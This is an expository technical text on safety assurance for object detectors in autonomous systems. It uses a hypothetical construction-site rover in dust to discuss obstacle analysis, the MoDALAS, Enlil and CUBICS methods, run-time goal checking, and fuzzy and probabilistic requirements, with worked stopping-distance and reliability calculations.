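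The second item in the list is a problem for G16. Halting is safe for the worker hidden by dust, but the truck that raised the dust may be about to reverse over the same ground. An engineer looking only for obstacles to the detector's goal would have no reason to consider the truck. With obstacle analysis, the engineer would find this problem if they remembered to repeat the process for G16 itself.

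ISO 21448 is a standard for road vehicles, so the rover's engineers would have to borrow from it. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the intended function is insufficient for the situation. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that makes the system react in a way that contributes to hazardous behavior. Here dust is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is the detector's weakness on low-contrast images. Recording the two separately is useful because they have different remedies. Watering the road addresses the dust, and training on dusty images addresses the detector's weakness.

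In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) work upward from the learned component. They classify its hazardous outputs by whether the outputs are accurate and whether the component is performing as engineers expected from its validation.

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly locates lane markings that roadworks have made obsolete, and follows them. |
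| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane. |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. It does so in a head-on encounter, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background. |

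Engineers would probably miss the two accurate modes if they analyzed only the goal "report lane markings correctly", because the component achieves that goal in both. The failure was in an assumption made elsewhere, that the markings on the road are the ones to follow.

The category of a dust-related miss depends on what the engineers know. If they tested the rover only in April, when there was no dust, the miss is unexpected with error. It becomes expected with error once they have measured the detector in dust. This matters because Smith and colleagues propose mainly preventive measures for the expected modes, such as including the known conditions in the training data and testing errors against safety thresholds. For the unexpected modes, they rely more on run-time monitors, fail-safe mechanisms and redundant components. They do not analyze interactions among several components, where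 STPA is most useful.

### Recording the assumption behind a design choice

Some uncertain conditions affect which design engineers choose. *Run-time Resolution of Uncertainty*, by Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo, describes REAssuRE, a method for recording an assumption that decided such a choice. Its "claims" are assumptions that the analyst could not verify at design time, so they are closer to GSN's assumptions than to its goals. REAssuRE uses i*, a goal notation in which each option helps or hurts "softgoals", which a system can satisfy to a degree.

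One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean at night or when the apartment is empty. Cleaning at night saves energy, but someone may trip over the machine. On balance, neither option is better. The analyst wants to save energy and believes the residents will be asleep, so she attaches the claim "no tripping hazard" to the link between night cleaning and the risk of tripping. The claim cancels that link's negative value, which makes night cleaning the better option. The claim depends on others, including that the residents sleep at night.

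At run time, the system compares these claims with monitoring data. If the data show people walking around at two in the morning, "family sleeps at night" is false, and so is the claim that depends on it. The link regains its negative value, and the system recalculates the total for each option. Welsh and colleagues intend the system to switch to the alternative automatically, using a rule that picks the option with the highest total. But in this example the two options were tied before the analyst added the claim, so refuting it only restores the tie. Somebody has to decide in advance which option wins a tie, and for a safety matter it should be the safer one.

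The rover's engineers could use the same method to choose its working hours. Driving in the daytime gets tools to workers sooner but exposes the camera to dust from trucks. The engineers might still choose daytime, on the claim that the haul road stays damp. If the rover's records for July show dust every afternoon, the claim is false and the engineers move deliveries to the hours before the trucks start. This works only if they have defined what measurement counts as "damp", or at least as "not dusty". Welsh and colleagues state the same limit. They have applied REAssuRE to an experimental flood-warning system on the River Ribble in England.

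### The trace row for dust

With these pieces, engineers can write down the whole connection from dust to the safety claim. MoDALAS defines two obstacles by how much recall falls in the simulated condition. In O1 the detector is degraded and recall falls by between 5 and 10 percent, while in O2 it is compromised and recall falls by more than 10 percent. The obstacles and resolution goals below come from Langford and colleagues, and the other entries are what the construction rover would need.

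| Part of the trace | Degraded detection | Compromised detection |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Thin dust from a passing truck | Thick dust from a passing truck |
| Affected component | Object detector | Object detector |
| Threatened requirement | Report people within braking range at the validated rate | The same |
| Obstacle | O1 | O2 |
| Resolution goal | G17: slow down and keep more distance | G16: halt |
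| Claim | At the lower speed, the rover can stop before reaching anyone it detects in thin dust | The rover halts before it can reach a person whom thick dust hides, and halts clear of vehicles |
| Evidence needed | Detection range in thin dust; braking tests on site ground | Time from the arrival of dust to standstill; a review of where the rover may halt |
| Quantity to monitor | Predicted state of the detector, speed, distance to objects | Predicted state of the detector, speed, position |

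The claim under G17 can be checked with a short calculation. A rover moving at speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 2 metres at a speed of 2 metres per second, and 0.75 metres at half that speed. If tests show that the detector finds people in thin dust only up to 1.5 metres away, the rover has to slow down, and 1 metre per second is slow enough for someone standing still. It leaves less margin for someone walking toward the rover. It also does nothing for the people whom the detector misses at any distance, so the claim covers only those it detects. The engineers need a separate argument for the rest, perhaps based on a bumper that stops the rover on contact at a speed too low to injure anyone.

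An engineer can also follow the row upward from the evidence. If loose summer gravel halves the deceleration, the stopping distance at 1 metre per second rises to 1 metre. The claim still holds with less margin, and the engineer knows to reconsider goal G17 if braking gets any worse. Both columns also depend on a correct prediction of the detector's state.

### Who decides that the list is long enough?

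The row covers dust, and the engineers can write similar rows for rain and lens flare. They then have to decide when to stop. Van Lamsweerde and Letier have a formal criterion for this. A set of obstacles is domain-complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs:

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G.

Completeness in this sense is relative to what the engineers know. In the runway example, the three obstacles are complete only if the engineers also know that the wheels will turn when they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. If the wheels can fail to turn for a fourth reason that nobody has thought of, an engineer who accepts that statement will get a formal proof of completeness that is wrong about the aircraft.

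For the rover's detector, the corresponding statement would be that it reports everyone who is in range, well lit and not obscured by dust, rain or flare. The engineers know this is false. They can make the list of obstacles formally complete by adding a last one, "the worker is clearly visible and the detector still misses her". Several of van Lamsweerde and Letier's refinement patterns produce a leftover case like this. It is worth including in the model because it reminds the engineers that they need a response to misses with no known cause, but it does not help them find those causes.

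In practice, deciding when to stop looking for obstacles is a judgment about risk. Van Lamsweerde and Letier want obstacle identification to be exhaustive for safety goals, yet they leave the stopping point to a cost-benefit analysis and end the cycle when the remaining obstacles are acceptable without further action. They answer the charge of incompleteness with the ambulance study, in which the method identified more problems than had actually occurred.

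In STPA, the analyst checks every command in the control structure against the same four types of unsafe action, which should make omissions easier to notice than in a brainstormed list. The analyst can still miss something when drawing the control structure or thinking up scenarios. ISO 21448 does not depend on a complete list. Developers use testing to look for unknown hazardous scenarios, then have to argue that the risk from those still undiscovered is acceptably low. Smith and colleagues present their modes as a guide to systematic thinking and state that the modes are not intended to be complete.

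Whichever of these methods is used, someone outside the project still needs to challenge the list. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote assurance templates for autonomous systems for the UK's defence laboratory. They count "certain hazards have not been treated" as a possible defeater of the whole case. Their hazard analysis template includes a claim that the analysis has identified all relevant scenarios, which gives reviewers a specific statement to challenge. They also held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates. For the rover, a useful reviewer might be a site foreman, who knows about the trucks, the new floodlights and the route workers take when it rains. The foreman can add to the list, but whoever is accountable for putting the rover on the site must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

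## How can a condition's effect on a learned component be predicted?

The rover can't directly measure how badly dust is affecting its detector, so it needs an estimate to decide when to slow down or halt. Enlil, a method from Michigan State University, simulates many dust clouds before deployment, measures how each one affects the detector, and trains a second network to recognize the harmful ones. CUBICS, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, uses labeled images from testing or operation to count how often a detector fails in each kind of weather.

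MoDALAS, which Langford and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2021, relies on behavior oracles that Enlil produces. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) explains how Enlil builds these oracles and how well they work.

### Searching for the dust clouds that matter

Enlil is meant for known unknowns such as dust. Engineers start by choosing parameters for the condition and a range for each. For example, a raindrop on the lens is described by its position, radius and blur, and a dust cloud by its density and intensity. Langford calls one set of parameter values a context.

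The engineers also define the categories that the oracle will predict. The rover's categories are "little impact" (recall falls by less than 5 percent), "degraded" (5 to 10 percent), and "compromised" (more than 10 percent). The last two correspond to obstacles O1 and O2.

Random sampling is a poor way to find examples of every category. When Langford sampled 1,200 lens flares at random for one set of driving images, about 50 flares were harmless for every one that caused a general loss of recall. An oracle trained on such a set can get most answers right by calling every flare harmless. Enlil uses an evolutionary search instead, and runs it separately for each category:

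1. Generate a set of random contexts.
2. Apply each context to a sample of images, run the detector on them, and compare its recall with its recall on the unaltered images.
3. Discard the contexts that fall outside the category.
4. Add the remaining contexts to an archive if they differ enough from those already there.
5. Combine and randomly alter contexts to produce a new generation, and return to step 2.

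In step 4, Enlil measures difference with a novelty score,

nov(p) = average distance from p to its k nearest neighbors in the archive,

where p lists the context's parameters and the detector's resulting performance. A search that rewarded only harm would probably return the thickest possible cloud again and again. Rewarding novelty produces a varied collection of harmful clouds, including thinner ones near the edge of the category.

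The search also needs far fewer simulations than random sampling. Enlil generated 1,409 contexts to collect 1,200 lens flares divided equally among three categories, while Langford projected that random sampling would need 24,233. The search added about an hour to each trial on one workstation, which is acceptable for work done before deployment.

### Training the oracle

The early layers of the oracle's network isolate the dust in the camera image and extract features from it. A later part estimates the context, here the density and intensity of the dust, and the last part converts that estimate into a category.

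Enlil trains the last part first, using the archived contexts and their known categories. It then freezes that part and trains the whole network to estimate the context from images with simulated dust. Langford chose this order so that the features would describe the dust rather than whatever happened to correlate with the category. Engineers can also check the estimated context. If the oracle estimates almost no dust in an image that is plainly full of it, its category is unreliable too.

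### How accurate the oracles were

Langford tested Enlil on two public collections of driving images, KITTI and Waymo, most of them taken in clear weather. In the unaltered KITTI images, the detectors found 88 percent of all objects but only 70 percent of pedestrians and cyclists. In the unaltered Waymo images, they found 95 percent of all objects. Langford then added simulated fog, lens flare, raindrops on the lens and falling rain to the images.

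These tests used different categories from the rover's. A context counted as a general loss if overall recall fell by more than 5 percent. It counted as a pedestrian loss if overall recall did not fall that much but recall for pedestrians fell by more than 1 percent. All other contexts counted as harmless. The table gives the average accuracy over the three categories, in percent, for oracles trained on 1,200 contexts. An oracle that always gave the same answer would score 33.

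| Simulated condition | KITTI, Enlil | KITTI, random sampling | Waymo, Enlil | Waymo, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.3 | 63.4 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| Lens flare | 81.6 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Raindrops | 85.6 | 77.5 | 72.8 | 63.3 |
| Rainfall | 63.4 | 57.6 | 59.6 | 49.4 |

Enlil's contexts gave a better oracle in every row, but the averages include poor results in some individual categories. On Waymo, the oracle correctly identified only 40 percent of the lens flares that caused a pedestrian loss. On KITTI, it recognized harmless rain as harmless only 27 percent of the time. A rover with that oracle would slow down or stop in most light rain, which is safe but would make the rover hard to use on a rainy site.

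Langford also built oracles for another rover, which has a camera and an ultrasonic range finder. They were 83 percent accurate for changes in lighting and 87 percent for raindrops. These oracles' categories were based on the F-score, which combines recall with the share of reports that are correct. Langford demonstrates the dust oracle in a construction-site scenario, where it triggers the slowdown, but gives no accuracy figure for it. The fog results are probably the closest substitute, since simulated dust and fog both act as haze, but they come from different detectors and categories.

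The rover can also use a prediction to choose between detectors, keeping the original for normal conditions and switching to a retrained one when an oracle predicts that the original will perform badly. Random changes in lighting reduced the F-score of the second rover's detector from 96.8 percent to 2 percent, while a version that Langford retrained on simulated lighting reached 60.7 percent. With raindrops, the original detector fell to 5 percent and the retrained version reached 87 percent. Switching helps much more with raindrops than with lighting, where even the retrained detector performed badly.

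### Counting failures by situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimate reliability from a record of what the detector found and missed. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. The evidence can come from test data or from "shadow mode", in which a component runs on a real machine without controlling anything.

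Suppose a detector has found r people in a situation and missed s. CUBICS calculates

belief = r / (r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2),

expected recall = belief + a × uncertainty,

where a is the recall the engineers assume before they have any data, usually 0.5. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected recall is simply a. As the counts grow, the uncertainty approaches zero and the assumption stops mattering.

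Herd and colleagues first tested the method on simulated failures in eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged on the true rates, and rare situations kept a higher uncertainty. They then applied it to a real detector, YOLOv12, using images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes with labels for weather and time of day. These are some of the results for people:

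| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The first row hides the last, because 22 people among more than 24,000 have almost no effect on the overall figure.

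The last row also has only 22 results. If they were independent, the true recall could plausibly lie between about 0.10 and 0.44. They may not be, because CUBICS counts people rather than images, and the detector would tend to miss people in the same foggy photograph together. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures can cluster this way. Still, even the top of that range is well below the result for clear days, so it seems reasonable to restrict the detector's use in fog until it has been tested further.

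With little data, the starting assumption, a, noticeably affects the estimate. Changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the foggy estimate from 0.217 to 0.283 but changes the clear-day estimate by only 0.0004. In the most extreme case, the images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which an engineer should take as a sign that more data is needed.

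### When the situation is itself uncertain

When a rover cannot determine whether it is in clear air or thin dust, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations by probability. If the detector misses someone when the rover estimates an 80 percent chance of clear air and a 20 percent chance of dust, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for clear air and 0.2 to the record for dust.

This avoids assigning the whole result to the wrong situation, but it also mixes the estimates for different situations. Suppose the detector finds 99 percent of people in clear air and 50 percent in dust, and the rover meets equal numbers of people in each and always gives the true situation a probability of 0.8. The estimate for clear air will settle near 0.89 and the one for dust near 0.60. More data will reduce the stated uncertainty without correcting either estimate. Herd and colleagues could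 not have found this problem in their simulated study because they assumed the situation was always known.

They examined wrong labels separately, by moving evidence from clear days into two harder situations. Even a small amount of misplaced evidence noticeably raised the estimate for fog at dawn. By the formula, moving 1 percent of the clear-day results, about 42 people, into the foggy record raises the expected recall from 0.25 to about 0.50.

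Herd and colleagues conclude that wrong labels mostly blur the differences between situations and do not lead to false confidence, because uncertainty increases with the share of misplaced evidence. Under their formula, uncertainty increases only for the situation that loses evidence. For the foggy situation, which gains evidence, it falls from 0.083 to about 0.03, so the estimate becomes both too high and too confident. On the rover, engineers should therefore be strict about what they count as evidence from dust, even if they have to discard many doubtful images.

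### From average recall to one worker

Both methods measure the detector, but the system-level requirement is about whether the rover hits people. The oracle is also limited because Enlil categorizes a dust cloud by its average effect over many images, and the last part of the oracle uses only the cloud's estimated density and intensity. Two images with the same dust should therefore get the same category, even if the worker is in front of the cloud in one and behind it in the other.

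The categories also describe how much performance drops from normal conditions. If the detector normally misses 1 person in 100, a cloud with "little impact" could raise that to almost 6 in 100. The detector Herd and colleagues tested missed about a third of the labeled people in clear daylight. A detector like that could be in the best category and still be unfit for the rover.

On the other hand, recall can make a detector look more dangerous than it is. Some of the people missed in the driving images may have been far away or mostly hidden behind cars, while the rover only needs to detect people within braking range and gets many chances to do so. Suppose recall falls to 0.92 in thin dust. If each camera image has an independent 8 percent chance of missing a worker, the chance of missing her in five images in a row is about 3 in a million. But if the dust completely hides 8 percent of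 workers for several seconds, the chance of missing her in all five is 8 percent. Recall is the same in both cases, but only the second seriously threatens the requirement.

Langford's pedestrian category partly solves this problem, because it keeps good results for cars from hiding worse results for pedestrians. Enlil also lets engineers define categories by system-level measures. The rover's engineers could simulate the whole drive and sort dust clouds by whether the rover stops in time, instead of by recall. The prediction would then be much closer to the requirement, but the engineers would need a simulator that models the planner and brakes as well as the camera. Herd and colleagues suggest giving more weight to dangerous misses or dividing situations more finely, and note that this requires more data.

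Even with an accurate estimate of the detector's errors, the rover's planner has to decide what to do. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) discusses conformal prediction, which gives a learned component's predictions a range with a guaranteed probability of containing the right answer. Finding the best action under uncertainty is computationally intractable in general, so most practical systems use approximations. A designer therefore has to test how a better estimate changes the behavior of the whole system. A more accurate oracle might not make the rover any safer if the planner brakes too late either way.

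### Simulated dust and real dust

Every accuracy figure for Enlil comes from simulated weather. Langford recommends Enlil for cases where the difference between simulated and real conditions, called the "reality gap", is insignificant. The simulated effects were made to look real to people, but a neural network may not respond to them as it would to real ones. Real dust also drifts between images, and some settles on the lens.

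As a check, Langford applied the raindrop oracle to two real images from the Waymo collection with water on the lens. It recognized the drop in both and predicted that the detector might fail. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, because an oracle that recognized only 22 percent of harmful raindrops would get both right about one time in twenty. By the same standard, the raindrop oracle would need 59 correct answers in a row to support a recognition rate above 95 percent.

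The rover's engineers would find such a test somewhat hard to run for dust, because Enlil's categories depend on comparing the same images with and without the condition, and nobody can photograph the same moment both ways. They could instead place mannequins at fixed distances along the haul road and photograph them before and after a truck passes. The difference in recall would show the true category of each dust cloud, which the engineers could compare with the oracle's prediction. An afternoon with a few dozen trucks would provide far more evidence about the reality gap than the two raindrop images.

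CUBICS avoids this problem when it uses real images, but real images of the worst conditions are scarce. The fog images, for example, included only 22 people. CUBICS also requires a way to identify the people the detector missed. The BDD100K labels provided one, but on the construction site someone would have to review the recordings or compare them with data from another sensor. Engineers therefore have good reason to simulate dust before deployment, when they have few recordings of it, and to correct the results with real counts later.

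### Checking the oracle

The oracle is also a learned component, so engineers who distrust the detector in dust have to ask how far they can trust the oracle. Its task is easier because it only has to judge the dust, not find a person behind it. It still sometimes overestimates or underestimates the dust, and how much these errors matter depends on how common dust is.

Suppose thick dust compromises the detector in 2 percent of encounters with people. Suppose the oracle recognizes 85 percent of these cases and raises a false alarm in 12 percent of the others, rates similar to Langford's better results. The oracle then fails to warn the rover in 0.3 percent of all encounters. This is a large improvement on 2 percent, but the rover's safety argument must still account for the missed cases. Only about one alarm in eight is genuine, so a site crew whose rover keeps halting in clear air will be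 tempted to turn the oracle off. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to real dust.

These errors may also coincide with the detector's, because both networks use the same camera and a fault that distorts the image can affect both. Conditions outside the oracle's training, such as flicker from new floodlights, need other methods that look for unfamiliar inputs. CUBICS has the same limitation, because it can't estimate reliability for a situation that nobody defined.

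The engineers could use the counting method to test the oracle on site. They would sort the rover's recordings by the category the oracle predicted, rather than by weather, and count the people the detector found and missed in each category. If the detector misses many people in images the oracle placed in the "little impact" category, the oracle is not protecting them, even if it was accurate in simulation. This check also works in uncertain situations, because the engineers always know which category the oracle predicted.

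## How does a running system check whether its requirements still hold?

The rover's software has to check the goal model against the oracle's predicted category and the rover's speed, distance from objects and brake condition. If a goal fails, the software has to choose a response, such as slowing down. Langford and colleagues' 2023 article in *Software and Systems Modeling* describes how MoDALAS does this inside a MAPE-K loop, the cycle of monitoring, analyzing, planning and executing.

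### Giving each goal a value

A program cannot evaluate a goal such as "keep a safe distance from objects" until someone states how to calculate whether it holds. MoDALAS uses utility functions for this. A utility function maps measured values to a number between 0 and 1,

u = f(s₁, …, sₙ),

where each s is a property of the rover or its surroundings, such as speed or battery level. A value of 1 means that the goal holds and 0 that it fails. In the laboratory rover's model, goal G14 has the function object_dist ≥ 0.8, which returns 1 if every object is at least 0.8 away (presumably in metres) and 0 otherwise.

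The two obstacles also have functions. O1 is true when the oracle's category is 1 ("degraded"), and O2 is true when it is 2 ("compromised"). The analysis step can therefore treat the neural network like any other part of the rover, because the oracle's category is a number it can look up, like tire pressure.

Before the rover drives, a program reads the goal model from a file and lists every variable in it. An engineer then links each variable by hand to a reading from the rover. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, call the link between a running system and its model a causal connection. If this link is wrong, the check can be wrong too. For example, if the engineer connected object_dist to a sensor that reports centimetres rather than the unit G14 uses, an object 10 centimetres away would have the value 10, and G14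 would be wrongly recorded as satisfied.

### From goal model to tactic

MoDALAS works down the goal model from the top and combines the utility functions into one logical expression. Here is a simplified version of the part that deals with the detector:

(not O1, or G17) and (not O2, or G16).

G17 is the goal of slowing down and keeping more distance, and G16 is the goal of halting. In clear air both obstacles are false, so the expression is true at any rover speed. In thin dust O1 becomes true, and the expression is true only if the rover has slowed down and moved farther from objects.

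A single goal can therefore score 0 without anything being wrong. In one evaluation by Langford and colleagues, G16 scores 0 because the rover is moving, which is acceptable as long as O2 is false. G9, which covers driving with no pedestrians present, also scores 0, but its alternative G10, which covers driving with pedestrians present, scores 1.

A true expression shows only that the rover has responded to poor detection as its engineers planned. The claim that this response protects people depends on the design-time evidence for G16 and G17, such as the braking tests.

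If the expression is false, MoDALAS looks for an adaptation tactic. A tactic has three parts:

- a pre-condition, taken from the utility function of an obstacle;
- a post-condition, taken from the utility functions of the goal that resolves the obstacle;
- a list of actions that should make the post-condition true.

MoDALAS picks the tactic whose pre-condition most closely matches the current state. If several fit, it picks the one with the highest priority. Engineers can set the priorities by hand or have the system adjust them according to how well the goals hold afterwards. On the construction rover, at least some priorities should probably stay fixed. If the brakes begin to fail while dust is degrading the detector, halting should always take priority over slowing down.

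### Thin dust and lens flare

The prototype ran in the software of a laboratory vehicle 1.1 metres long, with stereo cameras and an optional lidar. In the first scenario, the rover is photographing progress on a construction site and approaches a worker just as a dump truck leaves and raises dust. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Monitor: The oracle examines the dusty image and changes its category from 0 to 1.
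2. Analyze: The change triggers an evaluation of the goal model. O1 is true and G17 is false, so MoDALAS selects the tactic for a "cautious mode".
3. Plan: This step turns the tactic's actions into two settings of the rover's path planner, one for maximum speed and one for minimum distance from obstacles.
4. Execute: The rover adopts the new settings, slows down and passes objects at a greater distance.

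When the dust settles, the category returns to 0 and O1 becomes false. The tactic no longer applies, and the rover goes back to its previous speed and distance.

In the second scenario, sunlight reflects off the windshield of a parked vehicle and blinds the cameras. The oracle's category changes to 2, so O2 is true and G16 is false. The matching tactic sets the maximum speed to zero. The rover stays still until the flare disappears, then drives on.

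Both scenarios leave open when to return to normal. As thin dust drifts, the oracle's category may switch between 0 and 1 several times a second. If the rover sped up at each 0, it would spend part of the time driving fast through dust. The engineers could have it slow down at the first degraded image but speed up only after, say, 50 clear ones in a row, since waiting unnecessarily would only make the drive take longer.

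The lens flare has the opposite problem. A halted camera keeps facing the windshield, and Langford and colleagues expect the flare to end when the sun's angle changes or clouds move. The sun moves about a quarter of a degree per minute, so the rover could be stuck for a long time. It needs another tactic, such as calling an operator after a minute.

The rover must also detect when its information stops arriving. In the prototype, a change in a monitored value triggers the evaluation. If the oracle crashed in clear air, its last category might stay at 0, and the arrival of dust would not trigger an evaluation. Langford and colleagues monitor the camera's frame rate because a slow or missing feed may mean the camera has failed. The construction rover needs the same check on the oracle, and it should treat a missing category as category 2.

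### Requirements that can bend

So far every goal has either held or failed, which doesn't suit requirements that a system could miss slightly without harm. *RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) introduced a requirements language for such cases. In its example, an office must synchronize the contact lists on Alice's devices when she comes in and every 30 minutes after that. If the network fails, it cannot do this. An engineer could write an alternative for each kind of failure, but this would take many alternatives and still cover only failures that somebody had thought of.

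In RELAX, the engineer states where the requirement is flexible. The office must start synchronizing "AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE" after Alice enters and then "AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO" every 30 minutes. Other operators allow as many or as few of something as possible, or let the system delay an action as long as possible. "SHALL" still marks a binding requirement.

A relaxed requirement also records what the flexibility depends on:

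- ENV lists the facts about the environment that matter, such as where Alice is.
- MON lists what the system can observe, such as the signals from motion sensors.
- REL states how to work out the first from the second.
- DEP lists other requirements that the relaxation affects.

Whittle and colleagues separate ENV from MON because a system often can't observe what it needs to know. An aircraft with only direction-finding equipment, for example, has to compute its position from its distances to known waypoints. Similarly, the rover needs to know how many people its detector is missing, but it observes only the camera image and relies on the oracle to relate the two. Recording this relationship under REL would show a reviewer that the requirement depends on the oracle, which is a second neural network.

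To decide which requirements to relax, engineers identify the conditions under which each one might fail. If meeting a requirement is essential even under those conditions, it is an invariant and they must not relax it. The system can then give up part of a less important requirement to keep meeting the critical ones. On the rover, a good candidate for relaxing would be "photograph each part of the building as close as possible to once an hour", because dust slows the rover and delays the photographs, but the delay doesn't hurt anyone.

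### Calculating partial satisfaction

RELAX has a formal meaning in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. MoDALAS lets a utility function return such a degree and combines the results with these rules:

- For an AND refinement, the parent goal gets the lowest value among its subgoals.
- For an OR refinement, it gets the highest.
- A threshold, which a domain expert chooses, turns the degree into yes or no.

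The worked example is G20, the goal of having enough braking power. It has two subgoals in an AND refinement. G21 calls for a friction reading of 2 newtons, with a tolerance of 0.5 below that. G22 calls for a tire pressure of 221 kilopascals, with a tolerance of 14 in either direction. Within the tolerances, the functions are

u(G21) = (friction − 1.5) / 0.5, up to a maximum of 1,

u(G22) = 1 − |pressure − 221| / 14.

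In the third scenario, the rover's readings are slightly off target. The published scores correspond to a friction of about 1.9 newtons and a pressure about 0.7 kilopascals above or below 221 kilopascals.

| | Strict model | Relaxed model |
|---|---|---|
| G21, friction | 0 | 0.799 |
| G22, tire pressure | 0 | 0.95 |
| Whole goal model, degree | 0 | 0.799 |
| Whole goal model, satisfied? | No | Yes |

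The lower of the two scores is about 0.80, above the threshold of 0.5. Under the strict model, both subgoals fail, which would trigger a response to brake failure, such as calling a human supervisor. Langford and colleagues regard the deviation as insignificant and suggest that sensor noise could explain it.

The strict model is a weak baseline, though, because it requires a pressure of exactly 221 kilopascals, which a sensor that reports decimals will almost never show. Most engineers would have written a range instead.

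As long as the whole model uses one threshold, the relaxed model makes the same decisions as a strict model with wider ranges. With a threshold of 0.5, G21 passes when friction is above 1.75 newtons, and G22 passes when pressure is between 214 and 228 kilopascals. The lowest of several scores is above 0.5 exactly when all of them are, and the highest is above 0.5 exactly when at least one is. An engineer could therefore replace every fuzzy function with a plain limit without changing the rover's behavior.

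The degree is still useful when recorded over time. If G21 scores 0.95 in the morning, 0.8 at noon and 0.6 by three o'clock, the site crew can check the tires before the goal fails. It would help to record the score for each subgoal as well, since the combined score shows only the lowest one. Slightly low tires on slightly slippery ground get the same combined score as the slippery ground alone, even if the rover takes longer to stop with both.

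### Should braking power be relaxable?

An engineer following RELAX should first ask whether braking power is essential. It seems to be, because the rover avoids hitting people by stopping or steering, and both depend on grip. Langford and colleagues also say that only non-invariant requirements may be relaxed, but they do not explain why the braking power requirement qualifies.

They do say that the goals might be relaxed "if the visibility is poor" and the rover is moving at less than 10 metres per second. Accepting weaker brakes is sensible at low speed, but poor visibility is a reason to demand stronger ones, because the detector may not find a worker until she is close. And 10 metres per second is 36 kilometres per hour, which is much too fast for a small rover among people on foot.

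The tolerance lets the rover drive with a longer stopping distance. Suppose the stopping distance calculated earlier, 2 metres from a speed of 2 metres per second, applies at the target friction, and the rover's deceleration is proportional to the friction reading. The rover then needs about 2.05 metres to stop at 1.9 newtons, and about 2.14 metres at 1.75 newtons, where the relaxed goal is about to fail. If the rover keeps 2.5 metres from people, it can stop in time at both readings, but if it keeps only 2.1 metres, the relaxed goal lets it drive when it can no longer stop in time.

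It would be safer to keep one invariant, that the rover can always stop before it reaches a person, and to calculate the friction limit from that invariant. The limit then changes with speed. At 1.75 newtons, the rover can still stop within 2 metres if it slows from 2 to about 1.9 metres per second. RELAX is for trades like this, in which the rover gives up a little speed, which is not essential, to keep its ability to stop.

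The same calculation would help with another example in the article, a vehicle that must detect obstacles within 10 metres. Langford and colleagues relax this to "as close as possible to" 10 metres when the vehicle is moving at less than 10 metres per second, so detection at 8 metres is acceptable. But a car moving at almost 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, needs about 12 metres to stop, so even the strict requirement is too weak.

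If the concern is sensor noise, engineers can handle it separately by averaging several readings, or by measuring the noise and setting the limit accordingly. A tolerance of 0.5 newtons is a quarter of the target value, and the example does not show that the friction sensor is that noisy.

### Compiling the goal model into probabilities

*Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Solano, Caldas and colleagues, 2019) turns a goal model into formulas that calculate probabilities. It does this by extending *GODA*, a framework that combines goal models with probabilistic model checking. Unlike these probabilities, a fuzzy score of 0.80 does not mean that the rover will stop in 80 percent of cases.

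The example system is a set of wireless sensors that a patient wears. They measure heart activity, blood oxygen, temperature and blood pressure, and a central hub uses the data to detect emergencies. The lowest tasks in the goal model include reading a sensor, filtering its data and sending the result. Each task has a reliability r, a frequency of execution f and a cost w, which here is power consumption. Where a task depends on a condition, such as whether a sensor is available, a variable c is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The probability that the task runs and succeeds is

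P = c × f × r.

A program builds a small probabilistic model of each task, uses a model checker to convert it into a formula, and combines the formulas by following the goal tree. Values that are unknown at design time stay in the formulas as symbols. At run time, the system substitutes the current values and calculates the result. This takes much less computation than running a model checker on the whole system while it operates.

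Success probabilities combine differently from fuzzy scores:

| Refinement | MoDALAS with RELAX | Solano and colleagues | Result for 0.80 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Lower value | P₁ × P₂ | 0.80 and 0.76 |
| OR | Higher value | P₁ + P₂ − P₁ × P₂ | 0.95 and 0.99 |

Multiplying reliabilities shows the combined effect of several small weaknesses, which the fuzzy AND does not. But the multiplication formulas are correct only if the tasks fail independently. Suppose the rover can detect people with its camera or its lidar, and each misses 10 percent of them in dust. The OR formula gives a reliability of 0.99. If both sensors miss the same 10 percent because the same dust cloud hides them, the true reliability is 0.90.

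The goal model must also define success correctly. In the published model, monitoring vital signs succeeds if any available sensor delivers its data. The formula can therefore give a good result when only the thermometer is working, even though temperature alone is of little use for monitoring a heart patient.

### How well the formulas worked

Solano and colleagues tested the method in a software prototype of the sensor network. The controller aimed to keep the top goal's reliability at 90 percent, give or take 2 points, and power consumption at 0.47 watts, give or take 0.01. It could change how often the sensors took readings and how often the hub ran. They compared it with a second controller that worked from fixed assumptions, which were wrong in each scenario.

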